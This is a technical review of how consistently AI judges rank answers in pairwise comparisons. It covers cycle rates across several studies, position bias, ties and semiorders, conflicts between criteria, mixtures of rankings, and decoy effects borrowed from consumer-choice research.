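| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% (33%) | 1.2% (37%) | 3.3% (67%) | 1.1% (37%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% (47%) | 1.3% (43%) | 2.6% (53%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% (50%) | 2.5% (57%) | 2.4% (60%) | 2.3% (50%) |
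| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% (50%) | 3.6% (63%) | 3.4% (53%) | 2.9% (53%) |

Between a third and two thirds of articles had a cycle, and the researchers argue that low averages therefore hide widespread inconsistency. The contrast arises largely because each article has 56 triples, any of which can form a cycle. If each triple had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of a cycle, 36 per cent of articles would have at least one. The actual figure for Llama on coherence was 33 per cent. The same calculation for Mistral gives 90 per cent, but the actual figure was 50 per cent, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. Some concentration is inevitable because each verdict belongs to six triples.

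On one article, Mistral's coherence verdicts formed cycles in 17 of 56 triples (30.4 per cent), which was about a quarter of all its cycles on coherence. With eight answers, at most 20 triples can form cycles. A judge choosing at random would average 14 and often reach 17, so Mistral's verdicts on this article were no more consistent than chance.

The study's cycle rates suggest that the judge matters more than the criterion, although the study concludes the opposite. The rates range from 1.6 per cent for Llama to 3.5 per cent for Mistral when averaged over the four criteria, but only from 2.1 per cent for relevance to 2.9 per cent for fluency when averaged over the four judges.

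The researchers also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. For coherence, they compared the repaired rankings with plain rankings by win rate. The repair brought Llama's ranking of the eight summarizing systems closer to the human ranking, moved GPT-4o-mini's further away and left the other two judges' agreement with the human ranking unchanged. Each change was equivalent to only one pair of systems trading places. The researchers interpret this result as a sign that the cycles are "sparse noise", although they insist elsewhere in the study that the cycles are not random.

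### Prediction sets and judge error

The same four judges also scored every summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers used conformal prediction to turn each score into a range, called a prediction set. They set aside half the summaries for calibration and measured the gap between the judge's score and the average human score, rounded to a whole number. They chose *q* so that the gap was at most *q* for about 90 per cent of those summaries. For a new summary, the prediction set contains every score within *q* of the judge's score. If *q* is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5.

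If the new summaries resemble the calibration ones, these sets contain the human score at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however bad the judge is, but a bad judge's sets are wide. Depending on the judge, the average set held 2.8 to 3.2 of the five possible scores for relevance and 3.0 to 4.5 for coherence. For fluency and consistency it held 4.5 to 5.0, so it ruled out almost none of them.

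Judges tended to make larger errors when the sets were wider, with a rank correlation of 0.576 across all judges and criteria. Most of this correlation reflects differences between criteria. Within a single criterion, it was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

The link is so weak because *q* is the same for every summary, given a particular judge, criterion and calibration sample, so the width of the set depends only on the judge's score. If *q* is 2, a score of 3 always gives a set of five scores and a score of 5 always gives a set of three. The width can therefore show that a summary is hard to judge only to the extent that the score does.

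This also casts doubt on another of the study's findings. Different judges tended to get wide sets on the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 for three criteria and 0.10 for coherence. The researchers attribute this to how difficult the documents are. But two judges that give a summary similar scores will get sets of similar width, whether or not the document is difficult.

### Rates from other tasks

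*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions that call for an explanation. Each judge compared each pair of answers three times at temperature zero, and the majority verdict was used. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Despite these differences, all three judges agreed with human preferences in 68 to 69 per cent of pairs. The paper does not report how many triples it tested, so a margin of error can't be calculated for the violation rates.

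Meta's Llama 3 models also had fairly high rates of intransitivity. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested them on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several model answers to each prompt, and varied the order of the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model picked A over B and B over C, but did not pick A over C, in 10.8 per cent of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 7.6 per cent. When the judges assessed only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5 and 6.0 per cent.

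JEV did much better. In *JEV versus LLMs*, it compared every pair among 80 randomly chosen survey answers, and only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.78 per cent) were circular, giving a coefficient of consistence of 0.970. In the same study, JEV's probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.37 per cent of 11,841 ordered triples and strong stochastic transitivity in 80.21 per cent.

Older models may do just as well on this kind of task. On another measure, which works with an incomplete set of comparisons, JEV's choices were transitive in 98.18 per cent of cases. Six models from an earlier study, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, scored between 95.95 and 99.06 per cent on the same measure.

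Zarei and colleagues applied the strictest filter. They tested four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 200 articles with four summaries each, which makes 800 triples. They counted a triple only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. This left 117 to 365 triples, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, and position bias accounted for most of the exclusions. Cycles made up 0 to 1.7 per cent of the remaining triples for each combination of judge and layout, and 13 of the 2,032 triples across all eight combinations.

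### Order reversals in the Sage benchmark

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, introduced a benchmark called Sage, with 650 questions and six answers to each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. Thirteen judges each compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and could declare ties.

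Sage has two metrics. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the two orders gave different results, including a win in one order and a tie in the other. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a single ranking.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
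| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% | 2.45 | 6.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 41.5% | 2.09 | 6.57 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 46.7% | 2.38 | 7.45 |
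| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |

The second metric mostly repeats the first rather than measuring transitivity. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, because no ranking can match both of its verdicts. Each question has 15 pairs, so the number of changes is at least 15 times the share of unstable pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 15 × 0.250 = 3.75, out of a total of 4.08. Unstable pairs account for at least 89 per cent of the changes for every judge on both sets.

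The remainder limits how common real contradictions can be. If the verdicts on the stable pairs contradict each other, at least one of those pairs has to change in both orders, which adds two changes to the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's remainder of 0.33 on the hard set therefore means that at most one question in six had such a contradiction. On the easy set, fewer than one in a hundred did. The limit for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the hard set is higher, at 43 per cent of questions.

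The study also had 20 graduate students judge 50 questions. Their pairs were unstable 14.5 per cent of the time on the easy set and 33.2 per cent on the hard set, where their verdicts needed 6.52 changes per question. Three of the AI judges did better than the students on the hard set. But the researchers always gave the two orders of a pair to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while each AI judge's figures reflect only its own inconsistency. Combining several people's verdicts can also create cycles that no individual would produce, as with Condorcet's voters.

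### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | What counts | Result | Judge answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Cycles among all triples, three calls per pair | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Cycles among testable triples, majority of three calls | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% | 25% or 50% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Samples with A over B and B over C, but not A over C | 7.6%, 10.8% | 25% or more |
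| *JEV versus LLMs* | Cycles among all triples of 80 answers | 0.78% | 25% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Cycles among triples with the same winners in both orders | 0–1.7% | 25% |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Changes needed out of 30 verdicts | 1.1–4.4 (easy), 4.1–8.9 (hard) | at least 10 |

The choice of denominator can nearly triple the reported rate of cycles. Some researchers report the share of triples that are circular. Others take each chain (A over B and B over C) and report how often the judge fails to prefer A to C. A transitive triple contains one such chain, but a cycle contains three. If *r* is the share of triples that are circular, the share of chains that fail is 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*). JEV's 639 cycles are 0.78 per cent of its triples but 2.3 per cent of its chains. A judge that chose at random would have expected rates of 25 per cent by triples and 50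 per cent by chains.

The rates for long answers may be chain rates. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if B beats both A and C, because the third verdict then cannot complete a cycle. If they excluded every triple in which the first two verdicts ruled out a cycle, their figures would correspond to only 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples.

A cycle is also more likely when there are more answers to compare. A judge that flips a coin for each pair has a 25 per cent chance of producing at least one cycle with three answers, 62.5 per cent with four and 97.8 per cent with six. The share of articles or prompts with a cycle therefore means little without the number of answers compared for each.

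Asking about each pair more than once can lower the rate of cycles even if the judge stays the same. The Bradley–Terry judge in the running example produces a cycle 10.8 per cent of the time when asked once per pair. Taking the majority of three independent calls lowers this to 4.0 per cent. Asking twice, and keeping only the triples in which the two calls agree on every pair, lowers it to 1.8 per cent. The low rates that Zarei and colleagues found are partly due to this kind of filter. Jahan and colleagues' three calls probably reduced their rate by less, because the calls were rarely independent at temperature zero.

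Judges contradict themselves more often when the answers are close in quality. On Sage, every judge had a larger share of unstable pairs when one model had written all six answers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also reports more inconsistency on close pairs, and argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on them. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that cycles, too, are more common among close answers.

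The spacing of the answers also determines how the cycle rate changes as more answers are added. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if a Bradley–Terry judge compares answers spaced equally along a scale, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of answers, *n*. The number of triples grows with *n*³, so the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/*n*². This happens because each new answer lengthens the scale, so most triples soon contain answers that are far apart and easy to order.

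The researchers found that the cycle rates of three small models stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, in data on homeless households and emergency patients. They see this as a departure from the Bradley–Terry pattern. However, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons, and the expected cycle rate in a random subset equals the rate in the full set for any judge, including a Bradley–Terry one. Drawing more cases from the same population adds points within the scale's existing range rather than widening it.

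### Are contradictions with ties really contradictions?

When a judge may declare ties, each pair has three possible verdicts and three answers have 27 possible combinations. Thirteen of these fit a ranking with ties. The other 14 do not:

| Pattern | Combinations | Fits a ranking with ties | Fits a judge with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 2 | no | no |
| A over B, B over C, A ties C | 6 | no | no |
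| A ties B, B ties C, A over C | 6 | no | yes |

Judges can contradict themselves much more easily when ties are allowed. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that, among four answers, at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties. A judge that picked at random among win, loss and tie would contradict itself in 52 per cent of triples.

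*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Wang et al., 2026) attributes 85 to 90 per cent of transitivity violations to ties. Random verdicts would give 86 per cent, because 12 of the 14 contradictory combinations involve a tie. The finding on its own therefore doesn't show that AI judges have a particular weakness with ties.

The last pattern in the table need not be a contradiction. In 1956 Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, but is indifferent between cups that differ by only a hundredth of a cube, because the person cannot taste the difference. Hundreds of these small differences add up to one the person can taste. Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder.

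In a semiorder, each answer has a score, and the judge picks one answer over another only if the first scores higher by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise it declares a tie. Suppose the threshold is 1 and A, B and C score 1.6, 0.8 and 0. A ties with B and B ties with C, because both gaps are 0.8, but A beats C, because that gap is 1.6. The judge has a single consistent scale but cannot detect small differences on it.

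Sage's second metric would penalise this judge, because the metric only accepts rankings where A ties with C whenever A ties with B and B ties with C. To meet that rule, the judge would have to change two verdicts, one in each order. Some of what remains after subtracting unstable pairs could therefore come from coherent judges with a threshold, especially on the hard set, where differences are small.

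Even if a judge declares a tie whenever the gap between two answers is within a fixed threshold, some of its verdicts can contradict each other. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is more than twice the threshold, so a tie between them is a contradiction. Tripathi and colleagues were therefore right to count this pattern as a violation wherever their judges could declare ties. Sets of four answers allow two more checks. If A beats B and B beats C, no fourth answer can tie with both A and C, because it would have to be within one threshold of each. And if A beats B and C beats D, then A must beat D or C must beat B. The gaps between A and B and between C and D add up to more than twice the threshold. The gaps between A and D and between C and B have the same total, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold.

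Forbidding ties does not solve the problem, because the judge then has to pick between answers it cannot tell apart. If the judge in the example picks at random whenever the gap is below its threshold, it prefers B to A half the time and C to B half the time, but always prefers A to C. It produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time, as often as a judge that picks at random for every pair. It even fails weak stochastic transitivity, like the judge in Toyoda's hardest test case.

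## Why do AI judges produce these cycles?

A cycle has four likely explanations. The answers may be so close that the judge chooses at random. The order of the answers in the prompt may affect its choice. It may weigh several criteria, with different criteria deciding different pairs. Or it may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. The remedy depends on the cause. Random choices average out over repeated calls, and position effects largely cancel when the evaluator presents each pair in both orders, but a conflict between criteria persists however many times the evaluator repeats the comparison.

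### Near-equal answers

A Bradley–Terry judge produces more cycles when the answers are closer in score. If A, B and C have scores spaced 0.2 apart, the judge picks the better of two neighbouring answers 55 per cent of the time and produces a cycle 24.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as a judge that chooses at random. If the scores are spaced 2 apart, those figures are 88 per cent and 2.8 per cent.

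In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker looked for this effect in 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and 200 graded student essays. Six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-4B, compared pairs from each set in both orders, and the researchers counted a change of winner as a tie. Every judge picked the same winner in both orders more often when people had rated the two texts far apart. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini did so for 66 per cent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 per cent of the furthest quarter.

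None of the 12 combinations of judge and text set contained a strict cycle. In 3.6 to 29.3 per cent of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C, which is what a judge with a fixed threshold would do. The pattern that a threshold cannot explain (A over B, B over C, but a tie between A and C) occurred in less than 1 per cent of triples in 11 of the combinations and 4.9 per cent in the other.

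Counting changes of winner as ties removes most cycles by itself, so even a judge that guessed every verdict would show a strict cycle in only about 3 per cent of triples. The percentages suggest only about 240 triples per combination, so a true cycle rate of 1 per cent could have gone unseen. A judge that guessed throughout would still have produced about seven cycles per combination, and the judges produced none.

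Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the gap between the two scores, so a reversal on a close pair is weak evidence against any ranking. Gemma-3-4B picked the same school text in both orders 22 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 78 per cent, yet their rankings agreed almost equally well with the teachers' (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations, the accuracy of a judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on far pairs but only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs.

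Near-equality cannot explain a cycle that remains after hundreds of calls. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and each verdict is an independent draw, the majority verdicts settle into one order as the calls accumulate.

### Position bias

Position bias can produce a stable cycle even when a judge's underlying scores are consistent. Suppose A, B and C score 0, 0.7 and 1.4, so C is the best, and being shown first adds 1 to an option's log-odds of being picked. If the evaluator always shows A before B and both before C, the judge picks A over B 57 per cent of the time, B over C 57 per cent of the time, and C over A 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the comparisons in the same order gives stronger evidence of the cycle but does not remove it.

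Averaging the two orders removes the cycle. C now beats B 64 per cent of the time, B beats A 64 per cent, and C beats A 76 per cent. If position simply adds to the log-odds, the higher-scoring answer always wins more than half the time on average, even if the size of the bias differs from pair to pair. But a larger bias pulls the average closer to one half, so if the bias is much larger on some pairs than on others, the averages can fail strong stochastic transitivity even though the majority verdicts have a consistent order.

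In a November 2026 study of news summaries, Zarei and colleagues measured how much coherence remains once order effects are removed. They kept a triple only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. The table gives each judge's results with the article placed before the summaries and after them.

| Judge | Article | Picked the first slot both times | Picked the second slot both times | Usable triples (of 800) | Cycles among usable triples |
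|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 117 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 274 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 321 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 161 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 315 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 352 | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 365 | 1.1% |

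If the verdicts had been random, about a quarter of the usable triples would have been cycles, so the judges' rankings were nearly consistent wherever they had stable preferences. The smallest samples leave some doubt, because zero cycles among 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 per cent. The filter also discards triples in which the judge was guessing, so these rates do not show how many cycles came from position bias and how many came from options that were nearly equal.

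The two causes may be hard to separate even in principle. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they have to choose and see little difference in quality. They had judges assess informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, and tested two remedies. One let the judge call the summaries equal, and the other had it write an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Using both remedies reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. Much of the apparent preference had been indecision, since the judges now called the summaries equal in both orders in 51 to 67 per cent of comparisons and consistently picked a winner in only 9 to 29 per cent.

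The pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were hardly more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 out of a maximum of 1. This seems to count against the explanation, but similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, since two summaries can differ by only one wrong number and still be easy to rank.

### Several criteria

A judge can also produce a cycle without noise or position bias if it scores three answers on three criteria and, in each pair, prefers the answer that wins on more of them.

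| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The judge returns the same three verdicts every time, whichever answer comes first, so the cycle would pass Zarei and colleagues' filter. A judge that added up the scores would rank the answers A, B, C. Counting criteria produces a cycle because it ignores the size of each difference, so A's four-point lead over C in accuracy counts the same as C's one-point lead in clarity.

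Tversky proved that only strict conditions rule out such cycles. In his model, a person compares two options one criterion at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With three or more criteria, the choices are transitive for all possible options only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in scores (on a suitable scale for that criterion). For example, if a six-point lead counts for less than three times as much as a two-point lead, some set of options will produce a cycle. With two criteria, the conversion can be curved but must have the same shape for both.

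Tversky designed his gambles around an extreme case, in which people ignore a small difference altogether. The gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a slice of a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected students to choose between neighbours by the prize and between distant gambles by the chance of winning, so the weight on the chance of winning would change from pair to pair. One student described choosing this way. Of another 36 students who saw several versions of the gambles, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original steps, but only 6 did when each step in the chance of winning was twice as large.

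He found a similar effect when students chose between college applicants described by three criteria: intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 students whose earlier choices suggested a threshold, 30.7 per cent of triples were intransitive. The threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, while the best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9 per cent.

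*Transitivity of preferences* reconsidered the gambling data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found many of the data sets compatible with switching between transitive rankings. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of such rankings fits the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight students. But the count depends on the method. A 2014 Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against the mixture for three of the eight, and against weak stochastic transitivity for six.

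The dispute is still open. Ranyard and colleagues fitted two models of criterion-by-criterion comparison to Tversky's data and four replications. Among the people for whom these models made predictions, two thirds were best fit by a version that violates weak stochastic transitivity. But Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of the threshold rule. The gambles show how a shift between criteria could cause a cycle, but most of the evidence that it did so also fits a person who switches between consistent rankings.

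Evidence from AI judges suggests that judging on multiple criteria contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B compare several answers to each of 100 prompts, using a checklist written for that prompt. The judge gave either a single verdict based on the whole checklist or a separate verdict on each item. The researchers averaged the results over five calls and both answer orders, which reduced noise and position effects. Separate verdicts led to fewer cycles and more often left one answer that beat all the others. But cycles still occurred within single items, where a conflict between items cannot be the cause. Separate verdicts may also have helped because a narrow question can be easier to answer than a broad one.

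Real data can contain the same conflict as the worked example. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using six measures, including accuracy, speed and length of output. It had three measures at a time vote on each pair of models, and tried all 20 ways of choosing three measures from the six. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one of these combinations produced a cycle among three models. Such cycles are therefore easy to find, but the result doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic.

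*Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a training method that filters out cycles as noise, but acknowledges that the method may discard valid preferences when criteria genuinely conflict. The paper suggests looking for cycles with the same structure in many samples, since random errors would not keep producing the same pattern.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several consistent rankings, and that each answer draws on one of them. This could cause cycles. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60 per cent of calls, B, C, A in 20 per cent, and C, A, B in 20 per cent. It picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent, and A over C 60 per cent. The majority verdicts form the order A, B, C, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because 60 per cent is less than 80. If an evaluator makes one call per pair,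 the three verdicts form a cycle 28 per cent of the time.

In September 2026 the researchers reported tests of seven models with downloadable weights, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. None of the tasks involved judging answers to a prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI judges.

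The researchers measured how far each model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They first ordered the items by Borda score, an item's average win probability against all the others. For each triple with *i* ranked above *j* and *j* above *k*, the deficit is

max( max[ p(i,j), p(j,k) ] − p(i,k), 0 )

In the example with three rankings, the deficit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Averaging over all triples gives the model's overall deficit.

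Noise alone produces some deficit, so the researchers estimated how much to expect from a model with a single scale. They fitted a curve in which the win probability never falls as the gap in Borda scores grows. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and checked how often the simulated deficit was as large as the observed one. The method does not assume a particular curve, such as Bradley–Terry, but it uses Borda gaps in place of gaps between underlying scores, which is only approximately correct when the items are far apart.

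In nearly all cases, the observed deficit was too large for a single scale to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers then repeated the test for each combination of four prompt wordings and two presentation orders, and every result was significant at the 5 per cent level. The median excess over the simulated deficit ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, so some of the violations were tiny.

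Repeating the test in a fixed order does not rule out position bias. In each of these tests, the same item in each pair always came first. The example with scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 shows that a constant bias can produce a cycle in this situation. A constant bias would not explain the deficits in the pooled data, where each pair appeared equally often in both orders, but a bias that varied from pair to pair could.

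### Is a mixture the only alternative to one scale?

A random utility model gives each item a score plus random noise, and the item with the higher total wins. Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but their statement and simulated data cover only independent and identically distributed noise, meaning that each item's noise comes from the same distribution and is unrelated to any other item's. Models with correlated noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

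Suppose answers A and B are identical except for a small mistake in B. Whatever makes the judge rate one higher on a given call has nearly the same effect on the other, so the mistake decides the comparison. The judge might pick A over B 95 per cent of the time, B over an unrelated answer C 67 per cent of the time, and A over C 68 per cent of the time. The strong condition then fails by 0.27 (0.95 − 0.68), even though the judge has one stable set of standards.

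The mixture that the researchers propose is itself a random utility model with correlated noise, because the choice of ranking changes the scores of all items together. Their formula for the choice probability is

p(i,j) = sum over k of π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ( s(i,k) − s(j,k) ) ]

where π(k) is the share of calls that use ranking *k*, s(i,k) is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. With probability α(k), the model ignores the scores and flips a coin. The researchers allowed up to five rankings. The rejection of a single scale therefore leaves open whether the model switches between rankings or simply finds some pairs harder to compare than others, and the researchers list correlated noise as a limitation.

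They summarised the fitted weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings share it equally.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
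| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Some of the rankings seem to reflect different values. In human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the researchers found one ranking that favours saving children and pregnant women, with 59 per cent of the weight, and another that favours saving doctors and executives, with 26 per cent. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the more common human one. On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent.

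Eight combinations of model and task had an effective number of 1.00, but all eight failed the test of strong transitivity in every wording and order. A single ranking with coin flips always satisfies the strong condition, so the mixture cannot explain these violations. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest violations, with a median excess of 0.077 on half-lives. Position bias may have caused the violations, since these tests kept the order fixed. The highest numbers in the table are uncertain because the fitting procedure recovered up to four rankings well in simulations but did worse with five.

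The researchers also checked whether the mixture predicts new choices. They divided the pairs into five groups, hid each group in turn, and predicted its results from the other four. In most cases, the mixture's squared error was no higher than that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model or one with coin flips. The mixture helped most on the runaway car and half-lives. It helped little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though several models had two or more rankings on those tasks. Better prediction shows that one score per item misses a real pattern in the choices, but a model with correlated noise or several criteria might predict them as well, and the researchers didn't test either.

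### How far do the two studies disagree?

Zarei and colleagues found almost no cycles, while Chawla and colleagues rejected a single scale almost everywhere. These results are compatible because strong stochastic transitivity is a much stricter condition than the absence of cycles. A judge that picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 99 per cent and A over C 95 per cent fails the strong condition by 0.04, slightly more than the typical excess Chawla and colleagues found. But if an evaluator asks about each pair twice and keeps only the triples with the same winners both times, just 0.3 per cent of those triples will be cycles.

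The settings differed too. Zarei and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero, which hides most switching between rankings when a judge answers directly. Chawla and colleagues used each model's default temperature and kept the verdicts that changed from call to call. They also used mostly smaller models and compared 50 items at a time instead of four summaries of one article.

Repeated calls in both orders, at a temperature above zero, could help to separate the remaining explanations. Any mixture of rankings, including the one that Chawla and colleagues fitted, must satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits the sum of the three probabilities around a cycle to 2. A judge that counts criteria can exceed that limit, and in the worked example the sum is 3. If an AI judge exceeded the limit by more than sampling error and gave the same verdicts in both orders, neither guessing nor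 switching between rankings could fully explain the cycles.

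## Does an inferior third answer change which of two answers the judge prefers?

Almost all the tests so far used pairs of answers. To test the effect of a third, an evaluator can add a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the two. A coherent judge will rarely pick the decoy, and its preference between the other two should not change. Marketing researchers have tried such decoys on people since the early 1980s and found that they often change people's choices.

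### The attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products, giving two facts about each. One set contained these beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. The decoy costs the same as the target but has a lower rating, so the target dominates it, meaning that the target is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because it costs more. Adding the decoy raised the share of students who chose the target from 43 to 63 per cent. This attraction effect violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not raise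 the share of one already there.

Across six kinds of product, the target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The average gain was 13 points when the decoy was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, as with the beer rated 40. It was only 4 points when the decoy equaled the target on that attribute but was worse on the stronger one, as with a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier choices.

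Huber and colleagues suggested several causes. The decoy widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the target's 20-point disadvantage look smaller. But a decoy rated 30, which widens the range further, worked no better than one rated 40, so this cannot be the whole explanation. People may also compare the options in pairs and count wins, which would give the target an extra win over the decoy. An AI judge that compared a list of answers in pairs could make the same mistake.

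### The compromise effect

A third option can also change a choice without being worse than either of the others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products and apartments, including these:

| Apartment | Distance | General condition (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 11 miles | 90 |
| Middle | 6 miles | 75 |
| Near (not available) | 1 mile | 60 |

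When students saw only the first two apartments, half chose the one 6 miles away. When they also saw the nearest apartment, which they could not choose, 66 per cent chose the one 6 miles away, which was now a compromise between two extremes. Across five kinds of product, an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was in the middle.

Simonson argued that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option that is easiest to justify, and that an option is easier to justify when it dominates a decoy or is a compromise. Consistent with this, the attraction effect was stronger among students who expected to defend their choices in class, but the compromise effect was not. Many evaluators ask AI judges to explain their verdicts, so a decoy test could compare judges that give reasons with judges that don't.

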